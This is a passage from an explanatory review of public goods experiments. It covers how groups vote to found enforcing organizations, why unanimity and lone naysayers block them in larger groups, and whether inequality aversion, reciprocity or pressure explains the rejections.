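The working paper follows four groups round by round, two from each founding treatment. None of them founded an organization in the first three rounds. Between rounds 4 and 8, each group began founding full organizations and kept doing so for at least four rounds. Later, one player in each group stayed out at least once. The other three then rejected the smaller organization and gave much less. In three groups, the player who had stayed out offered to join again in the next round, and the group founded a full organization again. In the fourth group, a player first stayed out in the last round, so there was no later round in which to rejoin.

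Voting no could earn the three players more overall. In IF40, a rejection costs each of them 3.33 points in that round, but each earns 8.17 points more in every later round in which the fourth player joins, so one such round recovers the loss. In IF65, the rejection costs 18.33 points and the later gain is 13.17 points per round, so recovering the loss takes two rounds. Because the groups stayed together, even participants who cared only about money might have had a reason to reject a profitable organization.

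However, Kosfeld and colleagues chose these four groups as examples of groups that had a full organization most of the time. Participants in IF40 rejected three-member organizations 50 times in all. With only 11 groups, some must have done so repeatedly, so a single rejection did not always lead the outsider to join.

### Contributions and earnings

Players at the lower MPCR contributed about twice as much when they could found an organization.

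| | IF40 | PG40 | IF65 | PG65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average contribution, all rounds | 10.6 | 5.0 | 14.1 | 12.4 |
| Average contribution, first round | 9.8 | 12.4 | 12.9 | 12.9 |
| Average contribution, last round | 11.0 | 0.7 | 12.7 | 7.1 |
| Efficiency, all rounds | 51% | 25% | 70% | 62% |
| Efficiency, last six rounds | 62% | 9% | 77% | 52% |

The difference between 10.6 and 5.0 points is statistically significant (p < 0.01). Players in IF40 gave less than those in PG40 in the first round, but their contributions then rose to a peak of 15.3 points in round 18, while contributions in PG40 fell almost to zero.

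At the higher MPCR, the evidence that organizations helped is much weaker. Contributions averaged 14.1 points in IF65 and 12.4 in PG65, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.48). Players in PG65 had no enforcement but still averaged 14.7 points in round seven. Contributions in the two treatments diverged only towards the end, and the difference in rounds 15 to 20 was marginally significant (p = 0.10).

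Efficiency measures where a group's earnings fall between the lowest possible total, when nobody gives anything, and the highest, when everyone gives everything without paying for an organization. Because of the running cost, a group with a full organization in every round would reach 96 percent in IF40 and 98 percent in IF65. As with contributions, the improvement over the control treatment is significant at the lower MPCR (p = 0.01) but not at the higher one (p = 0.47). Over the rounds, efficiency fell significantly in both control treatments, rose in IF40, and did not change significantly in IF65.

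If selfish players founded an organization of exactly the threshold size in every round, efficiency would be 71 percent in IF40 and 48 percent in IF65. Real players did worse than this in IF40, where they rejected many organizations of three, and better in IF65, where their organizations often had more than the two members that theory predicts.

If selfish players could not settle who stays out, and each offered to join with the probability theory predicts, efficiency would be only about 18 percent in IF40 and 25 percent in IF65. The actual players did far better in both treatments.

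### Giving after a failed vote

After a failed founding vote, players are in the same position as those in the control treatments, except that they know an organization was possible and that someone refused it. In IF40 they gave 4.2 points on average after a failure, compared with 5.0 in PG40, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.23). In IF65 they gave 8.5 points, compared with 12.4 in PG65, a marginally significant difference (p = 0.07).

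A failed vote may therefore discourage people who would otherwise have given voluntarily, but the comparison is imperfect. Groups that often fail to found an organization may contain less cooperative people to begin with, which would make failure look more harmful than it is. But most failures happened fairly early, when players in the control treatments were still giving a lot, which would make failure look less harmful.

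Other experiments have also found poor results after a failure. Dannenberg and Gallier (2020), in *The choice of institutions to solve cooperation problems*, surveyed experiments in which players choose their own institutions. They found that a significant share of players fail to put one in place and often do badly afterwards, so they do not conclude that letting people choose is better than imposing an institution from outside. In Kosfeld and colleagues' experiment, the organizations that formed more than made up for the lower giving after failures, although in IF65 the net gain was small and could be due to chance.

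### Members who could disobey

Members in IF40 and IF65 could not break their promise, because their points went into the pot automatically. People might feel differently about founding an organization if its members could still hold back their points and be fined for it, so Kosfeld and colleagues ran another control treatment, IF40+, with 52 more people in 13 groups. Every player, including the members, chose a contribution in the third stage, and any member who gave less than the full endowment was punished.

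Players in IF40+ learned more slowly, which Kosfeld and colleagues attributed to the more complicated decisions, but there were no other significant differences from the main treatment. Detemple and Kosfeld later cited the study as showing that automatic commitments and sanctions are equivalent. This is somewhat too strong, because a comparison of 13 groups with 11 could miss a moderate difference. Still, the result makes it unlikely that players founded full organizations only because the experimenters had made disobedience impossible. The result applies to punishment that reaches every offender. An organization would be harder to trust when players vote if its fines were too low or if it caught only some of the members who cheat.

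## Does the result hold in groups larger than four?

Kosfeld and colleagues put four players in every group, but many real agreements need the consent of more than four parties. In 2020 Detemple and Kosfeld ran a version of the founding game with groups of four, eight and twelve. Groups of four founded an organization in 39 percent of rounds, groups of eight in 15 percent, and groups of twelve in 11 percent. Individual players in the larger groups were about as willing as those in groups of four to accept an organization that left a few people out. But a single refusal was enough to stop the organization, and a larger group was more likely to include someone who always refused.

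### Three group sizes

The 308 subjects came from the subject pool of Goethe University Frankfurt. Because of the pandemic they played online, in a Zoom meeting with cameras and microphones off, and they could write to the experimenter but not to each other. They formed 14 groups of four, 15 groups of eight and 11 groups of twelve, and each group stayed together for 20 rounds. At the end, the computer picked one round at random for each group, and players were paid €0.60 for each point they had earned in it. Before the first round, subjects had to answer control questions and could use a calculator page to see what members and outsiders would earn in organizations of different sizes, so they had a good chance to learn which organizations would be profitable.

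As before, each player starts with 10 points, the fee is 1 point per member, and the MPCR is 2.4 divided by the number of players. Members therefore earn the same in a group of any size if the organization includes the same share of the players. The table assumes that outsiders give nothing. If nobody gives anything, each player earns 10 points.

| | Groups of four | Groups of eight | Groups of twelve |
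|---|---|---|---|
| MPCR | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Member earns if half the group joins | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Member earns if three quarters join | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Member earns if all but one join | 17 | 20 | 21 |
| The only outsider earns | 28 | 31 | 32 |
| Member earns if everyone joins | 23 | 23 | 23 |

In this design, the temptation to stay out grows with group size. If the others go ahead anyway, a player who leaves the full organization gains 5 points in a group of four, 8 in a group of eight and 9 in a group of twelve, because a player who contributes 10 points gets 6 back at an MPCR of 0.6 but only 2 at an MPCR of 0.2. With the same MPCR in every group, the temptation would have been equal, but members would have earned far more from organizations in the larger groups. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of a larger group and a smaller individual share of the benefit,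 which is probably more realistic than a change in group size alone.

### How often organizations formed

Detemple and Kosfeld count an organization as almost full if it includes at least three quarters of the group but not everyone. That means three members in a group of four, six or seven in a group of eight, and nine to eleven in a group of twelve.

| | Groups of four | Groups of eight | Groups of twelve |
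|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds with an organization | 39% | 15% | 11% |
| Average contribution, out of 10 points | 5.99 | 3.17 | 2.40 |
| **Share of proposed organizations** | | | |
| Full | 37% | 12% | 2% |
| Almost full | 27% | 32% | 43% |
| Smaller | 36% | 56% | 55% |
| **Implementation rate** | | | |
| Full | 61% | 86% | 60% |
| Almost full | 44% | 11% | 13% |
| Smaller | 18% | 2% | 8% |

At least one player offered to join in nearly every round, so almost all failures to form an organization happened at the founding vote. Groups of four approved significantly more of the proposed organizations than groups of eight (p = 0.005) or twelve (p = 0.004). The difference between eight and twelve is not significant.

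Larger groups failed in two ways. First, it was rare for every player to offer to join, so the players rarely got to vote on the full organization, though they usually approved it when they did. Second, they often voted instead on organizations that were almost full, and they almost always rejected those.

Detemple and Kosfeld say their four-player treatment largely replicated the original experiment. The general pattern is the same. Most organizations that formed were well above the threshold size, and participants voted down more than half of the three-member ones. However, the Frankfurt groups of four were less successful than the original groups with the closest MPCR (0.65), which founded an organization in 60 percent of rounds and approved 91 percent of full ones. Even in their last ten rounds, the Frankfurt groups approved only 63 percent of full organizations. In their 2023 working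 paper, Detemple and Kosfeld attribute these failures to single players who occasionally voted no.

A few of the larger groups founded the full organization repeatedly. Everyone offered to join at least once in only five of the 15 groups of eight, but the published percentages imply that these five groups founded 30 full organizations between them. Three of the five founded 19 of the 30 in the last ten rounds. So eight people can learn to found the full organization and keep doing so, though most groups of eight never came close.

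Only two of the groups of twelve ever had every member offer to join. The percentages imply that groups of this size founded 25 organizations in 220 rounds. Of these, 3 were full, 12 almost full and 10 smaller. Most organizations in these largest groups therefore had outsiders, whereas the original groups of four mostly founded full ones.

Practice helped only slightly. In the last ten rounds, groups of four, eight and twelve founded an organization 43, 17 and 15 percent of the time, respectively. The average contribution in those rounds was 2.76 points in groups of eight and 2.07 in groups of twelve, both lower than over the whole experiment.

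Contributions fell in larger groups partly because players gave less when no organization formed. After a failed vote, players gave 3.70 points on average in groups of four, 2.15 in groups of eight and 1.60 in groups of twelve. If groups of twelve had founded just as few organizations but given 3.70 points in all the other rounds, their average contribution would have been about 4.3 points, roughly halfway between the 2.40 they actually gave and the 5.99 that groups of four gave. By this calculation, about half of the fall comes from having fewer organizations and half from giving less without one.

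In earlier public goods experiments, people contributed less when the MPCR was lower, which may help explain the lower giving without an organization. Disappointment may also play a part. Participants gave less after a failed vote in groups where more votes had failed, but this could also be because uncooperative people both vote no and give little. Detemple and Kosfeld ran no treatment without the founding stages, so their data cannot show whether the chance to found an organization helped the larger groups.

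### One veto among more voters

The votes provide little evidence that players became less tolerant of outsiders in larger groups. Detemple and Kosfeld calculated how often each player voted for almost-full organizations. Between 42 and 54 percent of players, depending on group size, always voted yes, and about 20 percent always voted no.

These naysayers made up 19 percent of the voters in groups of four, 24 percent in groups of eight and 16 percent in groups of twelve. The differences are not significant, and the share does not rise steadily with group size. Going by these percentages, 50 of the 254 people who ever voted on an almost-full organization were naysayers. The count probably includes a few people who voted on such an organization only once or twice and might have said yes another time.

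When everyone had offered to join, naysayers voted yes at least 96 percent of the time in every treatment, so they did not object to the organization itself. They did not differ significantly from other voters in age, sex, field of study or the number of control questions they got wrong. But they expected fewer people to offer to join, on average 55 percent of the group, while other voters expected 68 percent. They seem to have known that the full organization was unlikely, yet they rejected the almost-full one.

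The same share of naysayers is a bigger obstacle in larger groups, because each group is more likely to include one. If one person in five is a naysayer and groups form at random, at least one naysayer will be in 59 percent of groups of four, 83 percent of groups of eight and 93 percent of groups of twelve. Among the groups that voted on an almost-full organization, Detemple and Kosfeld found at least one naysayer in 42, 77 and 90 percent, respectively. Groups with a naysayer also passed fewer almost-full organizations, but that is partly true by definition, because any vote in which a naysayer takes part must fail.

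Players who voted no only some of the time also matter. When exactly one player had stayed out, the average participant voted yes 76 percent of the time in groups of four, 70 percent in groups of eight and 90 percent in groups of twelve. The next table shows how often everyone would vote yes if the votes were independent.

| Participants voting | Average "yes" rate | Calculated chance that all vote yes | Observed implementation rate |
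|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 76% | 44% | 44% |
| 7 of 8 | 70% | 8% | 12% |
| 11 of 12 | 90% | 31% | 28% |

The calculated rates are close to the observed ones. Organizations failed more often in groups of twelve than in groups of four, even though participants in the larger groups voted yes more often, a difference that is not significant. To pass 44 percent of the time, an organization needs an average "yes" rate of about 89 percent with seven voters and about 93 percent with eleven.

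Comparing only organizations that include exactly three quarters of the group also holds members' earnings constant. In the 2023 working paper, the implementation rate was 44 percent for three members out of four, 10 percent for six out of eight and 6 percent for nine out of twelve. If votes were independent, these rates would imply individual "yes" rates of about 76, 68 and 73 percent. The implementation rate can therefore fall sharply in larger groups even if individuals vote almost the same way.

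Repeated votes by the same group are not independent either, because a member who always votes no would make every attempt fail. If each seven-person vote had a separate 12 percent chance of passing, a group would have about a 72 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, but this calculation overstates how much trying again helps.

### Why rejections moved fewer outsiders

In the original experiment, rejecting a partial organization seemed to persuade some outsiders to join. This seemed to work less well in larger groups. After participants rejected an almost-full organization, each outsider offered to join in the next round 45 percent of the time in groups of four, but only 28 percent of the time in groups of eight and twelve. The gap was similar in the last ten rounds, so inexperience alone does not explain it. If rejection had worked as well in the larger groups as in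 groups of four, their many rejections should eventually have led to full organizations.

Wrong beliefs don't seem to explain it either. Outsiders underestimated the number of participants in 68 percent of cases in groups of twelve, compared with 39 percent in groups of four. So they often learned that more people were willing to participate than they had thought, which might have encouraged them to join.

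Detemple and Kosfeld suggest that outsiders in a larger group may feel less social pressure, or may find it easier to act selfishly while still thinking of themselves as fair, but they tested neither idea. They argue against a third explanation, that several outsiders find it hard to join at the same moment. If that were the whole problem, they reason, each outsider would still change their mind as often as in a small group.

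That argument leaves out how the payoffs change when there are several outsiders. Suppose an organization passes at the average rates in the experiment and nobody gives anything without one. In a group of eight where the other seven players offer, the last outsider earns about 21 points on average by joining and 12.5 by staying out. But if only six players offer, either of the two outsiders earns about 11 points by joining alone and about 12 by staying out, because an organization of seven is nearly as likely to fail as one of six. An outsider then gains from joining only if the other joins too. Almost-full organizations in the larger groups usually had more than one outsider, so an outsider who doubted that the others would offer had little reason to do so.

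In groups of four, the same calculation gives the only outsider about 18 points whether they join or not, because participants accepted three-member organizations and rejected full ones often enough to offset the gain from joining. Money alone would therefore not explain why 45 percent of these outsiders changed their minds. Some may have responded to social pressure, as Detemple and Kosfeld's suggestion implies, or may have expected the full organization to be more likely to pass than it was on average.

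Forming the full organization also required every participant to offer again at the same time. After an almost-full organization was rejected, each participant offered again in the next round 86 percent of the time in groups of four, 89 percent in groups of eight and 92 percent in groups of twelve. If these choices are independent, all three participants in a group of four would offer again 64 percent of the time, all seven in a group of eight 44 percent, and all eleven in a group of twelve 40 percent. If the single outsider also joins at the observed rate, the next proposal would be for the full organization 29 percent of the time in groups of four, 12 percent in groups of eight and 11 percent in groups of twelve. Even if outsiders in the larger groups had joined 45 percent of the time, the full organization would have been proposed only about 20 percent of the time in groups of eight and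 18 percent in groups of twelve.

According to the abstract of Detemple and Kosfeld's published article, individuals in larger groups are less willing to be bound by the organization's rules. The averages only weakly support this. In the working paper, 72 percent of players offered to be bound in groups of four, 64 percent in groups of eight and 69 percent in groups of twelve, and the differences were not significant. Most players were willing in groups of every size, but all of them were willing in the same round much less often.

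### Fairness or the voting rule?

The 2023 working paper uses data from the same 308 people, so it is not separate evidence, but in it Detemple and Kosfeld explain the results differently. They treat votes against partial organizations as evidence of social preferences, meaning that people care how their earnings compare with those of others. They call these preferences a "double-edged sword". People who dislike free-riding can push the last outsider to join in a group of four, but in a larger group they mostly just block the organization.

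In a draft from April 2025, Detemple and Kosfeld shifted their emphasis, blaming the voting rule and the outsiders' reluctance, and no longer mentioned fairness in the abstract. In the published article, they keep inequality aversion as one possible reason for voting no, but point out a problem with this explanation. A player in a larger group needs a much stronger aversion to reject an organization that lacks only one player, so more people should accept such organizations there, but Detemple and Kosfeld found no significant increase.

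The later explanation seems safer because the votes show that some people consistently refuse, and under the unanimity rule their refusals cause failures whatever their motives. Other evidence is needed to tell whether they refuse because of inequality.

All three versions contain a number that does not fit the design. In the translated instructions for groups of twelve, each point in the pot returns 0.15 points to every player, or 1.8 points in total. But in the same paragraph, the group's total earnings rise by 2.4 points, which requires an MPCR of 0.2. The stated threshold size of six also fits 0.2, since at 0.15 an organization would need eight members to be profitable.

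This is probably a misprint. The instructions contain at least one similar error, where they say that players in groups of twelve have 12 other group members instead of 11. If the players did face an MPCR of 0.15, members of a nine-person organization would have earned 12.5 points instead of 17, and the twelve-player results would partly reflect lower profits. The main finding would hold either way, because the instructions for groups of eight give the correct 0.3 and those groups failed nearly as often. Detemple and Kosfeld have published their data and code, which should settle the question.

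### Other evidence from larger groups

Only Detemple and Kosfeld appear to have varied group size in this game, so the rates for eight and twelve players come from just 26 groups. Other experiments with more than four players have each used a single group size, usually with different rules.

In *Voluntary Public Goods Provision, Coalition Formation, and Uncertainty* (Burger and Kolstad, 2009), 80 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, played in eight groups of ten. Each player could join a coalition, whose members then decided by majority vote whether they would all put everything in the pot. A coin toss settled ties. A player who joined could therefore have to contribute against their will, whereas any participant in Detemple and Kosfeld's game could veto the organization.

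Four groups had an MPCR of 0.3 and four had 0.6. Theory predicts coalitions of four players at the lower value and two at the higher. The average coalition had 3.5 members at 0.3 and 5.1 at 0.6, so more players joined when cooperation was worth more, the opposite of the prediction. Burger and Kolstad say they have no good explanation, though they note that people also give more in plain public goods games when the MPCR is higher.

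Even at the higher MPCR, where each unit in the pot produced 6 units for the group, only about half the group joined. In Detemple and Kosfeld's larger groups, roughly two thirds offered, even though each unit produced only 2.4. People may offer more readily when they keep a veto, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

Letting players form coalitions raised contributions from 29 to 38 percent of endowments at the lower MPCR and from 53 to 58 percent at the higher one. These gains are fragile, since almost the whole increase at the lower MPCR came from one of the four groups. That group, which played the coalition game before the plain game, contributed 49.5 percent with coalitions and 14.5 percent without. The other three groups averaged 35 percent with coalitions and 34 percent without.

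Burger and Kolstad's votes also show how demanding a unanimity rule would have been. Coalitions made 314 decisions, and members were unanimous in 172 of them (55 percent), including some decisions to give nothing. If a single "no" had been enough to stop the members from contributing, at least 45 percent of the decisions would have been not to contribute. Majority voting avoids this problem, but only by binding members who voted no.

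*On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, by Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, also reports an experiment with groups of ten in which few players joined when members had to contribute the amount that was best for the coalition as a whole. Requiring less of each member did not attract more players. The published version, *Participation and Commitment in Voluntary Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (2014), reports that more players joined when the members set a minimum contribution themselves, but there was a trade-off between how many joined and how much they committed to give.

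Field studies are more encouraging. Detemple and Kosfeld cite research on shared natural resources in which medium-sized groups, of perhaps 60 to 80 households, organize themselves most successfully. These groups are far larger than any in the founding experiments. But researchers did not assign households to groups at random, and a successful organization may attract or keep more members, so a group's size can be a result of its success as well as a cause. Villagers who share a forest or pasture can also usually talk to the people who are holding out, which the players in Frankfurt could not do.

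## Why do participants reject an organization that would pay them?

Most participants vote for a partial organization that would pay them, and in groups of every size a minority of the voters cause the rejections. When three of the four players in Detemple and Kosfeld's experiment had offered to join, 76 percent of their votes were "yes", but 56 percent of the proposed organizations failed. Each failure had about 1.3 "no" votes on average, so usually one person stopped the other two. The average was about 2.4 when seven of eight players voted and 1.5 when eleven of twelve did.

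These participants may dislike earning less than the outsider, or resent the outsider for refusing to help. They may hope a rejection will persuade the outsider to join in the next round. Some may assume the group will accept only an organization that everyone joins, and others may not realize that a smaller one would still pay them.

Kosfeld and colleagues think the main reason is fairness, partly because participants rejected organizations less often at the higher MPCR, where a rejection costs them more. But most of the other explanations also predict fewer rejections at the higher MPCR. Participants lose more by acting on resentment, pressure on the outsider takes longer to make up for the lost earnings, and a gain of 18 points is harder to overlook than a gain of three.

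Naysayers accepted full organizations 96 to 100 percent of the time, so they can't have been voting at random. They objected to binding themselves while someone else stayed free, but they could have had several motives for objecting to that.

### How many people should object to a lone outsider?

Inequality aversion is the easiest motive to test with numbers. In 1999 Fehr and Schmidt proposed a rough distribution of α, the strength of people's dislike of earning less than others. They based it on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and both get nothing if the other player rejects the offer.

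| α | Share of people | Smallest share of the money they accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | Any positive amount |
| 0.5 | 30% | One quarter |
| 1 | 30% | One third |
| 4 | 10% | Four ninths |

A participant in IF40 should reject a three-member organization if their α is above 0.48, as it is for 70 percent of people in this distribution. In IF65 the threshold is 2.66, so only 10 percent should reject. Kosfeld and colleagues report how often organizations passed, but not how individuals voted. If the votes were independent, the implementation rates imply that about 39 percent of participants voted "no" in IF40 and 28 percent in IF65. The model therefore predicts too many rejections in IF40 and too few in IF65.

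The error in IF40 is less serious than it looks because it comes from the 30 percent of people with an α of 0.5, who are barely above the threshold. By the model's formula, they get a utility of 19.89 from joining the organization and 20 from rejecting it, so a tiny change in the payoffs would reverse their vote.

The thresholds also rest on the false assumption that nobody gives anything voluntarily. The next table recalculates them using the average amounts that outsiders gave, and that all players gave after a failed vote, much as Detemple and Kosfeld did for their own experiment. It also includes two-member organizations in IF65, which are profitable for their members but leave two outsiders.

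| Proposed organization | Predicted "no" votes if only members give | Threshold α with actual giving | Predicted "no" votes with actual giving | "No" votes implied by the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three members, IF40 | 70% | 0.58 | 40% | 39% |
| Two members, IF65 | 70% | 0.62 | 40% | 39% |
| Three members, IF65 | 10% | 3.2 | 10% | 28% |

With this correction, the model fits two of the three cases almost perfectly. Some of this close fit is luck, because the distribution has only four values and any threshold between 0.5 and 1 gives the same 40 percent prediction.

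The model clearly fails in the remaining case, three members in IF65. It predicts that 73 percent of these organizations would pass, but only 37 percent did. Dropping the assumption that votes are independent doesn't help. The other 63 percent were each rejected by at least one of three members, so at least 21 percent of individual votes were "no".

People who offer to join may also differ from those who stay out. If selfish players stay out more often, the voters will be more averse to inequality than the population. But even if every lone outsider had an α of zero, the share of voters with an α of 4 would rise only from 10 to 13 percent.

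A more serious weakness is that the 59 three-participant votes in IF65 came from at most 11 groups. One very averse person in a group with a persistent outsider could have caused many of the failures. Conversely, a group that soon persuades everyone to join stops holding these votes and drops out of the sample.

The assumed distribution may also include too few people with a strong aversion. In Detemple and Kosfeld's groups of four, the α threshold for rejecting a three-member organization was 1.24 after they allowed for actual giving. Fehr and Schmidt's distribution puts 10 percent of people above that, but 24 percent of the votes were "no". Detemple and Kosfeld cite an earlier experiment that measured α directly, in which about 18 of 61 students (30 percent) had an α of at least 1.25. Such a population could easily produce the rejections in their groups of four. It could explain the rejections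 in IF65 only if nearly all of the 18 had an α well above 1.25.

The formula is also open to question because it averages over all the other players, which gives a lone outsider in a group of four only a third of the weight. If members compared themselves only with the outsider, the threshold for three members in IF65 would fall from 2.66 to 0.89, and the model would predict 40 percent "no" votes instead of 10 percent. Inequality aversion can therefore account for roughly as many rejections as the experiments found, but the prediction depends too much on details to confirm that it is the cause.

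### Is it the gap or the refusal?

Reciprocity means treating people as they treat you, which here means refusing to help someone who will not help you. In the founding game, it predicts almost the same votes as inequality aversion. When three participants in IF40 reject an organization, the outsider's earnings fall from 44 points to 20, which both punishes the outsider and makes everyone's earnings equal. Detemple and Kosfeld accept that their analysis of inequality also covers reciprocity, provided members see staying out as deliberately unkind.

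Experiments with simpler games have separated the two motives. Fehr and Schmidt's (2006) survey describes a ten-dollar ultimatum game that Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher ran. When the proposer could have offered an equal split but chose to keep eight dollars and offer two, 45 percent of responders rejected the offer. When the proposer's only alternative was to keep all ten dollars, 9 percent rejected the same offer. The gap in earnings was the same in both cases, so the difference in rejections must come from what the responders thought of the proposer.

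The same researchers also changed what a rejection does. In the standard game, where a rejection leaves both players with nothing, 56 percent of responders rejected the split of eight and two. In another version, a rejection took two dollars from each player, so the gap between them stayed the same. Inequality aversion gives no reason to reject in that version, but 19 percent still did. Going by these figures, a wish to punish can explain about a third of the rejections in the standard game.

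People also react to unequal outcomes that nobody chose. In an experiment by Theo Offerman, subjects were 67 percent more likely to reduce another player's earnings after a deliberately low offer than after a computer-generated one, but some did so even after the computer's offer. Fehr and Schmidt conclude that dislike of inequality and desire for revenge both matter, and that revenge seems to be the stronger motive when two people deal with each other directly.

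An outsider in the founding game is like the proposer who could have offered an equal split, because the outsider could have joined and chose not to. Reciprocity is therefore a plausible reason for the extra "no" votes in IF65. But the percentages can't be carried over to the founding game. An outsider in a group of four may have stayed out only because they expected the organization to fail, and participants may know that.

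### Pressure on the outsider

Because the groups stayed together, rejecting a partial organization could earn participants more money overall, but only if the outsider responded by joining and enough rounds remained. The table shows how many rounds this would take in Detemple and Kosfeld's experiment, using the average rate at which outsiders joined after a rejection. The calculation assumes that nobody gives anything without an organization, that outsiders who join stay in, and that every full organization passes.

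| | 3 of 4 join | 7 of 8 join | 11 of 12 join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to each participant of one rejection | 7 points | 10 points | 11 points |
| Gain per later round if the outsider joins | 6 points | 3 points | 2 points |
| Chance that an outsider joins next round | 45% | 28% | 28% |
| Rounds needed to recover the cost | 3 | 12 | 20 |

In a group of four, voting no to pressure outsiders into joining is a sensible investment for most of the game. In a group of twelve, even a rejection in the first round would not earn back its losses by the end. Recovering them would take 20 rounds, or about 16 after allowing for what players gave after a failed vote, which is still most of the game. If naysayers were mainly investing in future earnings, their share should be much smaller in the larger groups, but it was about the same. They also expected fewer people to offer to join than other voters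 did, which is odd if they were counting on persuading the last outsider.

Participants who rejected the organization may not have made this calculation, and some may have overestimated their influence. The last round is a better test because participants can no longer gain by pressuring others. Fehr and Schmidt rely on last-round choices in other experiments for the same reason. In the public goods game where players can fine one another, about 80 percent of players contributed everything in the final round. They apparently expected others to punish free-riding even though the punishers had nothing left to gain.

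Kosfeld and colleagues' article doesn't report the last-round votes on partial organizations separately. But in one of the four groups that their working paper follows, three players rejected a partial organization in round 20, and pressure cannot explain that vote because it was the last round.

If pressure were the main reason for rejecting partial organizations, participants should also have accepted more of them in the last round. In IF65, groups founded five partial organizations in round 19 and three in round 20. This suggests that pressure was not the main reason, but the numbers are tiny, and players may also have proposed a different number of partial organizations in each round. Kosfeld and colleagues have made their data public, so anyone could count the votes.

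Another test is to change partners every round, so that nobody meets the same outsider twice. The closest evidence comes from a two-player game in Cason, Saijo and Yamato (1999), *Voluntary Participation and Spite in Public Good Provision Experiments*. Subjects in the United States and Japan decided whether to take part in providing a public good that would benefit both players either way, and no pair met twice. The Japanese subjects were more likely to act spitefully in the early rounds, giving up money to reduce the other player's earnings, but their contributions eventually became more efficient than the Americans'.

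Cason, Saijo and Yamato, in *Non-excludable Public Goods Experiments*, report a similar result from a game in which players could first commit to giving nothing. Fewer players made this commitment as the rounds went on, and the researchers attribute the change to spite rather than kindness.

So some people will pay to hurt a player who opts out even if they will never meet that player again, which can make opting out less common. Everyone in the pool then benefits, and the person who paid gets only a small share of the benefit. These games had no organization and no founding vote, and the difference between the two countries suggests that spite varies from place to place. The results make it likely that some participants would still reject an organization if their partners kept changing, but they don't show how many.

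### Expectations and mistakes

If the full organization is a focal point, that could affect the votes as well as the offers to join. A participant who is sure that somebody else will reject any smaller organization loses nothing by voting "no" too. A group could then come to reject every partial organization even if nobody minds the outsider. But then most participants should vote "no" together, and in Frankfurt most voted "yes".

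Doubt about whether others will cooperate is a powerful obstacle in some related games. In *Reducing strategic uncertainty increases group protection in collective risk social dilemmas*, Steimanis, Struwe and colleagues (2025) studied groups facing a shared danger, in which some members could pay to protect everyone and others had to rely on them. When the researchers removed uncertainty about what others would do, groups protected everyone 4.5 times as often and wasted 73 percent less.

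However, this kind of doubt can't explain a "no" vote in the founding game, because the unanimity rule protects participants from being bound without the others. Not knowing whether the organization will be worth having may still keep people from offering to join.

Steimanis and colleagues found that voluntary payments from the people who needed protection to those who provided it worked about as well as removing the uncertainty. Such payments also make earnings more equal and let the recipients show goodwill. An outsider in the founding game can give to the pot only after the vote, which is too late to influence the participants.

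Confusion seems a weak explanation for the Frankfurt results. Before the first round, every subject had to work out in control questions what players earn if nobody gives anything, and what members and outsiders earn if half the group joins. In a group of four, the answers are 10, 11 and 22 points. Every subject had therefore seen that members gain even when only half the group joins, and that outsiders earn twice as much as members. Naysayers made about as many mistakes on these questions as other voters did. Subjects also didn't become more willing with practice. Groups of four accepted 44 percent of almost-full organizations over all 20 rounds and 41 percent in the last ten.

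Some participants in Amsterdam may have voted "no" because they hoped to benefit from other people's voluntary contributions without contributing themselves. In IF40, a player who gave nothing after a failed vote could expect about 25 points, while a member of a three-member organization earned 25.5. A selfish player therefore lost only about half a point by rejecting the organization, and anyone who expected slightly more generosity than usual would have preferred to reject it. The same player would still accept the full organization, which pays 31.5 points, just as naysayers do.

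This may account for some of the "no" votes in IF40. It explains the votes in IF65 poorly, because the same plan would earn about 37 points there instead of 45. It also explains the votes in the groups of twelve poorly, where the plan would earn about 13.5 points instead of at least 21 when eleven players had offered to join.

### How an experiment could separate the motives

The existing founding experiments cannot separate inequality aversion from reciprocity, because every outsider chose to stay out and every rejection closed the gap in earnings. They can only partly separate either motive from pressure, because the groups never changed. Four changes to the original design would each remove at least one reason for voting "no".

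| Reason for voting "no" | Partners change every round | A random draw picks the outsider | Rejection leaves the gap unchanged | The screen shows all earnings, and nobody can give after a failed vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike of earning less | Remains | Remains | Disappears | Remains |
| Reciprocity | Remains | Disappears | Remains | Remains |
| Pressure on the outsider | Disappears | Disappears | Disappears | Remains |
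| Confusion, or hope of others' giving | Remains | Remains | Remains | Disappears |

For the random draw, the computer would choose one player who cannot join in that round and tell everyone. If the other three founded the organization at an MPCR of 0.4, the outsider would still earn 44 points, but would not have refused to join. If participants accepted the organization much more often than when the outsider had chosen to stay out, reciprocity or pressure would be the likely reason for the difference, and a version with changing partners would distinguish between the two.

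The experimenters could keep the earnings gap between the outsider and the participants unchanged by paying the outsider a bonus of 20.67 points after a failed vote. A rejection would then cost each participant and the outsider the same 3.33 points. People who dislike only the inequality would accept the organization, while someone who wanted to punish the outsider could still reject it. Rejecting it to pressure the outsider into joining would be pointless, because the outsider would earn 40.67 points after a rejection and only 31.5 in a full organization.

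All players, including those who stay out, should also state how they would vote for each possible number of participants before they learn the actual number. The experimenters would then have everyone's votes on organizations of the same sizes, not just the votes of people who offered to join. A separate task, such as an ultimatum game, could measure each person's α beforehand. If the people who vote no had no higher α than the others, inequality aversion would be hard to defend as the explanation.

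## Do other founding rules work better?

Because a single veto can stop an organization in the founding game, experimenters have tried other rules. Some take away the veto, some fix the required membership beforehand, and some ask members to contribute less. In groups of four and six, the most successful rule, set beforehand, let the organization start only if everyone joined. Most of the other changes solved one problem but made another worse. When a majority could found the organization, for example, more of the proposed organizations passed, but fewer people offered to join.

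### Fixing the minimum beforehand

A minimum participation rule removes the founding vote. The players know in advance how many of them must join, and the organization forms automatically if enough do. *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods* (Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt, 2012) compared three such rules at the University of Hamburg. The 196 subjects played ten rounds in fixed groups of four, with 20 points each and an MPCR of 0.4. Running the organization cost nothing.

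In 17 of the groups, the organization started only if all four players joined. In another 16, three were enough. In the last 16, all four had to join at first, but if they didn't, everyone chose again and three were then enough.

| | All four must join | Three are enough | All four, then three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds with a full organization | 57% | 9% | 35% |
| Rounds with three members | – | 35% | 18% |
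| Rounds with any organization | 57% | 44% | 53% |
| Average contribution, out of 20 points | 13.6 | 9.3 | 12.4 |
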